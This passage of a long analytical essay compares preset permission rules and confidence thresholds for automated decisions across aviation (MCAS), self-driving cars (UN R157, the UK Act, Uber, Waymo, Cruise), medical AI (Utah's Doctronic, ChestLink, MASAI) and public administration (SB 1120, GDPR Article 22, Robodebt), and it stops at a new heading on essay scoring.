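Crews knew about MCAS by 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The plane's left sensor had failed, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The pilots cut power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised, but at high speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force on the tail. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated false activations. The NTSB agreed that these were a cause, but argued that their report should have given more weight to how the crew managed the trim and thrust. Even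 if the NTSB was right, regaining control took more than using the cut-out switch.

Four seconds can be enough time for pilots to act. They are expected to respond to a TCAS instruction within about five, and they usually can because they have practised one response to one spoken instruction. The Lion Air crew had to work out which of several alarms mattered, and nobody had told them that the system responsible existed. Process engineers would not have relied on an operator in that position.

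MCAS also limited each action but not the total. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, but the system could start again after the pilot had corrected it. A $50 refund limit with no daily maximum has the same weakness. After a few activations without enough correction, a pilot might be unable to hold the nose up with the control column. Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft and then gives control back, whereas MCAS and the captain of flight 610 spent minutes moving the stabiliser in opposite directions. EASA's concept paper has a principle against this for AI: a task may belong to the person or the system, but never to both at once.

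Boeing had also raised the limit during development. In its first design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to slower flight, dropped the g-force condition at those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments. The FAA therefore approved MCAS's authority to act without fully understanding it.

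The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the rule for when MCAS may act. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column. Pilots receive simulator training on it.

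Suppose each sensor gives a dangerously high reading once in 100,000 flights, and airlines make a million flights a year. A system that trusts one sensor would act wrongly about ten times a year. If the two sensors fail independently, both would be wrong on the same flight only once in 10,000 years. But the frozen sensors at Perpignan and Bilbao show that one cause can affect several instruments, and then their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right.

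A confidence rule might have prevented the crashes if the software had estimated its confidence from both sensors and treated disagreement as a reason to stop. An estimate based only on the left sensor would have been high and wrong. In its repair, Boeing made the useful part of a confidence rule a condition of the permission. Doubt about the sensors can now stop MCAS from acting, but MCAS gets no extra authority when they agree.

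MCAS is strong evidence against trusting an assignment of authority just because people wrote it down first. It did what its rule allowed, and 346 people died. But because the assignment was made in advance, investigators could trace the single sensor, the 2.5-degree limit and the assumed reaction time to design decisions that people had made. Regulators could have asked about all three before the aircraft entered service.

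### Giving whole flights to automation

In all four systems, the crew stays in charge of the flight and the machine performs a task within it. Air traffic control could instead divide the work by flight, with a computer managing routine flights and controllers concentrating on complex ones. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany, has explored this with Delft University of Technology. Gijs de Rooij, Clark Borst and colleagues at Delft have studied it in simulations with professional controllers.

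The criterion is the complexity of the individual flight, which depends heavily on the traffic around it. An airliner flying level on its planned route, with nothing near its path, needs little more than a greeting and a handover to the next sector. One that has to climb through several streams of traffic needs much more attention. A centre could write such criteria as a permission list, or let the computer take any flight for which its confidence is high enough.

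Dividing flights is more complicated than dividing refunds because flights affect one another. Suppose a sector contains 20 aircraft, 12 controlled by the computer and 8 by a person. Of the 190 possible pairs, 96 contain one aircraft from each group. Most of those pairs will never come close, but when one does, the centre needs a rule about who moves which aircraft, or it risks conflicting instructions like those that led to the Überlingen collision. It could require the computer to move its own aircraft, or pass both aircraft to the controller, but the second choice would add to her work just as the traffic became difficult.

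A simple flight can also become complex. A thunderstorm could do this to a dozen flights within minutes, and the controller would receive them all at once, without having followed any of them from the start. Under EASA's Level 2, she would also be accountable for the flights that the computer still handled. Simulations can show whether controllers find this division of flights workable and where they want the boundary. They reveal much less about rare failures, which are the most important ones in aviation.

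## What do road vehicles show?

Most motorists have far less training than a pilot or an air traffic controller, and may be watching a film when a car's software has to give control back to them. Engineers therefore declare in advance the conditions in which the software may drive, such as the type of road, the speed, the weather and the boundaries of a mapped area. The industry calls these conditions the operational design domain.

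The rules for when a car may drive itself work as a permission list with one task, driving, and many conditions. The car can check some conditions against reliable records, such as a digital map that shows whether a road is a motorway. Others, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain, need a threshold for sensor readings, as the refund desk's check for unopened boxes does.

### The handover under UN Regulation 157

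UN Regulation No. 157 sets international rules for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. These systems may operate only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The regulation limited them to 60 km/h when it came into force in January 2021. An amendment described in UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. The amended text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, took effect on 4 January 2023.

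A manufacturer can declare a lower limit. In 2024, German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for up to 95 km/h.

When a car is about to leave its limits, the handover works like this:

1. The system issues a transition demand, a warning that tells the driver to take over. It also turns off any film or game on the car's built-in screens.
2. It keeps driving while the driver gets ready, and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds.
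3. If the driver hasn't taken over after at least ten seconds, the car begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. After a severe fault, it can begin this sooner.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 160 metres to stop. It must therefore issue the demand more than half a kilometre before a limit known in advance, such as the end of a motorway. It can't do that for a sudden downpour, so it has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

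Process engineers would install an automatic function here, because ten seconds is too short to count on an operator. The regulation likewise requires the car to stop itself, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a danger. The car must also record when the system was on, when it issued a transition demand and when the driver took over, so that investigators can establish whether the system or the driver was in control.

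Regulation 157 governs how the car behaves and leaves the driver's legal duties to each country.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) ties legal responsibility to a vehicle's declared limits. It allows the Secretary of State to authorise a vehicle that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. Each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle meets that test. A car might meet it on a dry motorway but not in a snowstorm or a city centre.

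Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the government can order the entity to prevent a repeat or compensate the people affected, and can suspend the authorisation.

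The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. Another part of the Act, UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives, with exceptions.

| What happens | Can the user-in-charge be prosecuted for the driving? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself within its limits | No |
| The car changes lane dangerously before the time for taking over has run out | No |
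| The time runs out, the user hasn't taken over, and the car commits an offence | Yes, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response, as its authorisation required |
| The user takes over and can't avoid a crash that the car's earlier driving caused | No, if the user drove as well as a careful and competent driver could |
| The user tampered with the car to make it drive itself outside its limits | Yes |

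The Act enforces the duty to respond to a transition demand through the rule in the third row. It does not make ignoring the demand a separate offence, but the user loses the immunity when the time to respond runs out. The immunity never covers the user's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge could still face prosecution.

Under EASA's Level 2, the pilot answers for the whole flight, including the part the AI controls. The British Act instead transfers liability for the driving along with control. But a user who claims immunity must prove that the car was driving itself and that the time allowed for taking over hadn't run out. The user may need records from the company that would have to answer for the car if the claim succeeded.

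A vehicle with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. If the operator's breach of its licensing duties is the sole cause of a traffic offence, the government can't order the self-driving entity to put it right. The Act thus distinguishes a fault in the vehicle from a fault in running the service, even if one company is responsible for both the vehicle and the service.

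In late 2026, nobody in Britain had the user-in-charge's immunity yet, because the government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The minister responsible, Lightwood, published a draft in June and planned to put the statement to Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

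The part of the Act on passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Pilot services may run without a driver, but Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) notes that the vehicles must be listed under a 2018 law. That law makes insurers compensate people injured by a listed car that is driving itself, and lets them recover the money from whoever was at fault. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must also consent to the permit for any service in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends transferring the power to grant these permits to Transport for London.

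Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the software company Wayve launched London's first paid robotaxi service on 3 September under the existing rules for private hire cars. A licensed driver must sit ready to intervene and remains legally responsible while the software drives.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was doing a similar job in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was alone in an Uber test car that was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road.

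According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. The engineers had added this delay to prevent sudden stops for false alarms, and were relying on the operator to brake if necessary. The software sounded no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

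The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that comes from monitoring reliable automation. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Her case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but she had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road. Uber's mistake was relying mainly on one person's unbroken attention to guard against software its engineers knew was unfinished.

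The British Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because a car that needs someone to monitor it can't pass the self-driving test. For the same reason, it wouldn't protect safety drivers in British trials. Connick (2026), a transport official, explains in the letter *Automated passenger services permitting in London* that trials under the government's code of practice must always have a licensed person who is "ready, able, and willing to take control".

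### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs cars with no one in the driver's seat. The cars drive themselves within a set area but can send questions to remote staff, whom Waymo calls fleet response agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). This arrangement combines fixed operating limits with escalation to a person.

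On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars already had permission to continue. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that it had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car would sometimes send an agent a request to confirm its choice first, and the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The agents fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

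Waymo's account doesn't give the exact trigger for a request, so it may not be a numerical confidence threshold. Whatever the trigger, requests rose because one event caused the same difficulty in many cases at once, as happened at the refund desk when a supplier changed its receipts.

Unlike a refund claim in a queue, a waiting car blocks the road. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, saw in photographs of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. It noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

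During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the cars' software with information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it started out, and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

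The update should let the cars decide more cases alone. This is safer than lowering the confidence threshold when the queue of requests gets long, because news of a power cut is evidence about why a traffic light is dark, but it doesn't show whether a pedestrian is about to step out. Waymo left out how many cars stopped, how many requests they sent and how long they waited. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the company had too few agents or its cars sent too many unnecessary requests.

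### The Cruise collision

Waymo's cars waited for help with something they already had permission to do. A car run by Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, instead moved when it should have stayed still. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked but ran her over, then stopped before moving again.

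The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its preset response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car set off again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule because it clears the road for other traffic. But Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had not recognised that the woman was under the car, although a side camera had captured her legs.

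A confidence rule would have helped only if the software had assigned low confidence to its reading. A stricter preset rule to stay still and call for help after any collision that might involve a person would have been more reliable. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still in more such cases. Stopping was the right response for Cruise's car, but it contributed to the problem at San Francisco's dark junctions, so engineers can't choose one fallback for every situation.

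Cruise then made it harder for regulators to learn what had happened. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because its Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the collision. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

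### Tracing the failures to people and companies

The accounts of these events assign fault in different ways.

| Event | Design | Operation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | The one-second delay before braking, and no provision for pedestrians outside crossings | Vasquez's failure to watch the road | Uber's poor supervision and weak safety culture |
| Cruise, 2023 | The misread collision and the pull-over response | No failure by a safety driver, because the car had none | Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging |
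| Waymo, 2025 | Confirmation checks designed for a smaller fleet | Slow answers from the remote team | No independent finding in Waymo's account |

In Tempe and in the Cruise case, investigators could identify a specific design choice because engineers had written the response in advance and the car had recorded what it did. Waymo could explain why its confirmation checks existed, but its public account doesn't show why one car asked for help at a dark junction while another drove through. This is only modest evidence for preset rules, because the inquiries also differed in other ways. The NTSB could demand evidence from Uber, whereas Waymo was explaining its own failure.

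The British Act would let the government get the missing information by requiring the self-driving entity or the operator to hand over its records and produce staff for questioning. Withholding information relevant to safety would be a crime. The maximum sentence for an individual would be five years in prison, or 14 if the withheld information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

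## What do medicine and public administration show?

A doctor signs a prescription, a radiologist signs an X-ray report, and a benefits agency puts its name on a demand for repayment, so patients and citizens usually know whom to question about a decision. When software takes over, the signature can stay on the document even though the signer no longer decides anything. Medicine has tried both a permission list and a confidence rule. In public administration, legislators have sometimes specified by law which decisions a machine may make.

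### Utah's list of renewable drugs

In October 2025 Utah signed a 12-month agreement that lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

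The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), ends with a list of 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, depression and asthma. The software may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, but it may not start or change a treatment.

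According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which recent kidney tests are relevant.

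A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that supplies records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes the case.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
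4. If it judges the renewal appropriate, it sends it to the pharmacy. It escalates cases that are complex, contradictory or outside clinical guidelines.

The last step adds something like a confidence rule to the permission list, because the software escalates when complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement doesn't give those thresholds, so a pharmacist can look up whether the software may renew a drug, but not how doubtful a case must be before a doctor sees it.

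Doctors gradually check less of the work. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review every renewal before it goes out. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press reports describe these phases differently. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, they sample 10% of cases in the second phase. If the second account is right, the company has planned far less checking than the agreement requires.

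### Who answers for a renewal

Under the agreement, an injured patient can still sue Doctronic, and the company must protect the state from claims. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

Utah's licensing division promises not to act against the doctor named on a prescription if she relies on the AI, does nothing except lend her name to the renewal, and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is fair to her, since she didn't make the decision. But the name the patient sees on the label belongs to someone the division has agreed not to discipline for the renewal. Unlike the person in Elish's moral crumple zone, who is blamed for something she didn't control, this doctor is spared blame even though her name stays on the prescription.

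Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. Slides the state later presented to its medical board listed changes to clarify liability among the improvements to the pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, had called the contract murky on liability, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

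A patient who wants to challenge a renewal has some help. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and she can ask for a doctor at any stage. The company must also log every decision point, but the agreement exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that providers must keep medical records and make them available to the patient. An official may therefore be able to get the log more easily than she can.

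### Early results and changes to the list

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, roughly six or seven of the 72. A second doctor then looked at those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal 97% of the time. This measure is generous because it counts a renewal as correct even when the doctors disagreed.

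Doctors thought 31% of the escalations were too cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would let the software decide more cases without adding any drugs to the list.

The safety record is encouraging but short. About three months after launch, the state had heard of no serious incidents, according to a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The doctors who supplied the five-month data worked with Doctronic and were still authorising every request, so the results show how the software's advice compared with theirs, but not what happens when it acts alone.

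The sample is also too small to reveal rare harm. If 250 patients each make one request and the software renews 72% of them, doctors will have checked 180 renewals. Even if none was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as one in 60.

The strongest objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which in April recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board said that nobody had consulted it before launch and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. State officials replied that they had vetted Doctronic's plan and that doctors were reviewing every recommendation.

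The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also defended the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense a 30-day emergency refill without a doctor's authorisation. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. But the office conceded that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot does. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records without making this a condition of renewal.

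The critics got the list changed. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to particular drugs, and the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. It also proposed that patients taking any of three drugs that reduce clotting answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and that any positive answer send the case to a doctor. The state's slides record one drug removed, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

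This is good evidence for one advantage of a list. A pharmacist who knew nothing about Doctronic's model could see flecainide at number 79, explain why it was dangerous and ask for its removal. She could not have objected in the same way to an unpublished threshold.

Utah has since approved more pilots, and some of their terms respond to these complaints. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outside evaluators will assess them. August AI's software will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults and, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Nolla Health's software will choose new prescriptions, but only from eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the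 reviews, but each prescription will still carry the name of a clinician who didn't write it.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

A hospital needs software that estimates how likely each chest X-ray is to be normal, because it can't write a useful list of normal X-rays in advance. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues a final report without a radiologist when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal. It leaves every other image to a radiologist.

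The Danish researcher Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the ChestLink software in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Chest imaging specialists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software correctly cleared 120 of the normal X-rays and missed 10 of the abnormal ones, one of which showed a critical problem.

ChestLink caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, but of the 130 reports it would have issued without a radiologist, 10, or one in 13, would have been wrong. Letting it report alone would also have reduced the number of X-rays radiologists had to read by only about 8.5%.

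Radiologists' ordinary reports did worse on the same test, mentioning an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal cases and 93.5% of the critical ones. Part of that gap may be because busy radiologists leave out findings they don't think are worth writing down, such as an old, harmless scar. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a human signature as proof that somebody found everything.

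In 2024 Plesner and colleagues tested a different product on 1,961 patients, 730 of whom had unremarkable X-rays, and varied the threshold. At settings that caught at least 98% of the remarkable X-rays, the software could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, or 9% to 20% of the whole workload. They then loosened the threshold until the software missed about as many findings as the radiologists' reports. Its misses were more serious, and it overlooked critical findings in 2.2% of the remarkable X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. A hospital that set its threshold only by counting errors could therefore match its radiologists' error rate and still harm more patients.

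Both studies used old images, so no patient depended on the software. In live use, if the software missed a patient's cancer, no radiologist would have seen her X-ray, so none could explain the miss. She would have to ask the hospital that adopted the threshold and the company that built the software, and they could tell her how often it errs but perhaps not why it cleared her.

### Fewer readers in breast screening

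Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard method or to one that used an AI risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the standard group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with hardly any increase in false alarms. The most important test came later, when the trial compared interval cancers, which appear between screening appointments and are often cancers that screening missed. These occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group. The trial was designed to show that the new method was not worse, and it did.

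The MASAI trial is strong evidence for using a machine's estimate to decide where people should look, but weaker evidence for removing human review. A radiologist read every scan, signed every result, and could see the regions the software had marked as suspicious. Radiologists probably found some of the extra cancers because of those marks rather than because of how the trial divided the work.

In 2022, Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues simulated a bolder arrangement using 114,421 past screening examinations from Denmark. The software declared low-risk scans normal without a reader and sent the most suspicious ones straight for recall, while radiologists read those in between as usual. This reduced the radiologists' reading by 62.6% and false alarms by a quarter. The simulated system found 779 of 1,118 cancers, compared with the 791 radiologists had found. Twelve cancers is a small difference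 for about 71,600 unread scans, but a screening programme would have to explain to some women whose cancers were missed that it had chosen not to have anyone read their scans.

| Arrangement | What the system settles alone | Measured errors | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals, first phase | Nothing yet, though it recommended 72% of renewals | Doctors wanted more information on 9% of those | A named prescriber |
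| ChestLink, on past X-rays | About 8.5% of X-rays, reported as normal | 10 of 130 were abnormal | No radiologist, in live use |
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read a scan | No increase in interval cancers | A radiologist, every time |
| Danish screening simulation | 62.6% of scans | 12 fewer cancers found than by radiologists | No radiologist, for those scans |

Researchers could count ChestLink's misses against a known answer and compare them with those of human readers. Nobody has comparable figures for the drug list, because doctors are still deciding every case and no one has yet followed enough patients to measure harm. Yet a confidence threshold gives a patient very little basis for challenging a decision. The two rules also suit different kinds of danger. The danger of flecainide is known beforehand and similar for many patients, so a list can exclude the drug. A shadow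 on a lung is specific to one patient, so a person or machine has to examine that patient's image to find it.

### Systems that may approve but not refuse

Some legislators set the machine's authority by outcome instead of by task. They let it approve a case on its own but require a person to make any refusal. In Chow's terms, no level of confidence is high enough for the machine to refuse on its own.

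California adopted this approach for health insurance in SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025. Under the law, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The ban doesn't mention approvals, which insurers commonly automate, but a strict reading of the sentence about who determines medical necessity could cover them too.

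The law doesn't ensure that the professional thinks about each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using software that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a quick check on low-cost tests. If ProPublica was right, a doctor signed every denial but could have explained hardly any of them to the patient. SB 1120 at least gives such patients a legal argument, because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds.

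Canada's immigration department divides decisions on visitor visas in a similar way. Since 2018 it has used software to pick out routine applications, at first from China and India and later from everywhere outside Canada. The software can approve these applicants' eligibility, but an officer still checks whether there is a reason to bar them, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers assess all other applicants in the ordinary way.

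If the software was trained on past decisions in which officers distrusted a certain kind of traveller, applicants who resemble those travellers will still wait longer and face closer questioning. A person will make each decision and be able to explain it, but the decision letter is unlikely to mention that a quicker route existed.

A one-way right protects people only if refusal is what hurts them. For insurance and visas it usually is, and a wrong approval hurts the insurer or the state instead. Doctronic's software also works in one direction, because it can renew a prescription but passes most cases it won't renew to a doctor. But there the dangerous mistake is a wrong approval. A patient on a drug that has begun to damage her kidneys may be happy to get another 90 days of it, and she has no reason to complain until she falls ill. Utah's division protects access to medicine, so it needs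 the drug list to protect safety.

### Laws that fix the decider in advance

German law limits full automation according to the kind of judgement a decision requires. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for its own assessment. A fee set by a statutory table could qualify, but a hardship exemption that an official may grant if she thinks it fair could not, even if software predicted her answer with 99.9% confidence.

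Another section of the Act protects people with unusual circumstances. An authority that automates its decisions must consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would have missed.

German tax law adds something close to a confidence rule inside this limit. Tax offices may assess a return automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle it, and they use risk filters to find such cases. The law also requires them to send officials a sufficient random sample of returns, which tests those the filter did not flag. It forbids publishing details of the filters if that would endanger fair and lawful taxation. A taxpayer can't learn why her return was picked, although an auditor inside the tax administration can check the filter.

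Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

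Companies had hoped to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, by adding a person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed much of that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

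The ruling matters for any workplace where a clerk relies on a machine's score, because his signature may not take a case outside Article 22 if he accepts almost every recommendation. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a refused phone contract, the same court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

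In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the new wording would instead list when such decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The original wording applies until Parliament and the member states agree to a change.

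Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, sorts systems by the harm they could do and requires notice, explanation and a way to appeal. Before launch, a department answers a questionnaire, receives an impact level from I to IV, and publishes the result. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department can therefore tell the public beforehand who will decide, whatever confidence its software later reports. However, the department fills in its own questionnaire, and an optimistic answer could lower the level.

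### Robodebt and the unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a fixed rule can fail on a national scale. From 2016, the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a total for the year. The system divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

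Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, when she earned nothing. The system would spread her earnings over the whole year and flag A$1,000 a fortnight as hidden income during the months she was on benefits. She would owe a debt unless she could disprove this with payslips that might be years old.

The scheme shows that a rule people write in advance can be clear and traceable but still illegal. Every step was predetermined and easy to describe, and Australian law allowed the department to use computer programs for its decisions. But the law did not allow a debt based on averaging alone, as government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began.

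Individuals could challenge their debts, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled more than once that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher and more public forum, but the department didn't appeal, and it kept using averaging for everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

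A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes could later name the ministers and officials responsible, because documents recorded who had known what. Its 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel", but by then most of the damage had been done. A right to appeal was little use to the student unless somebody had to apply the tribunal's reasoning to the next case.

A confidence rule might have caught some errors, since averaging income is unreliable for people with irregular work. But it wouldn't have supplied the missing legal basis, because a government that is 95% sure someone owes money still has to show a court that the person owes it.

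### Scoring essays in Texas

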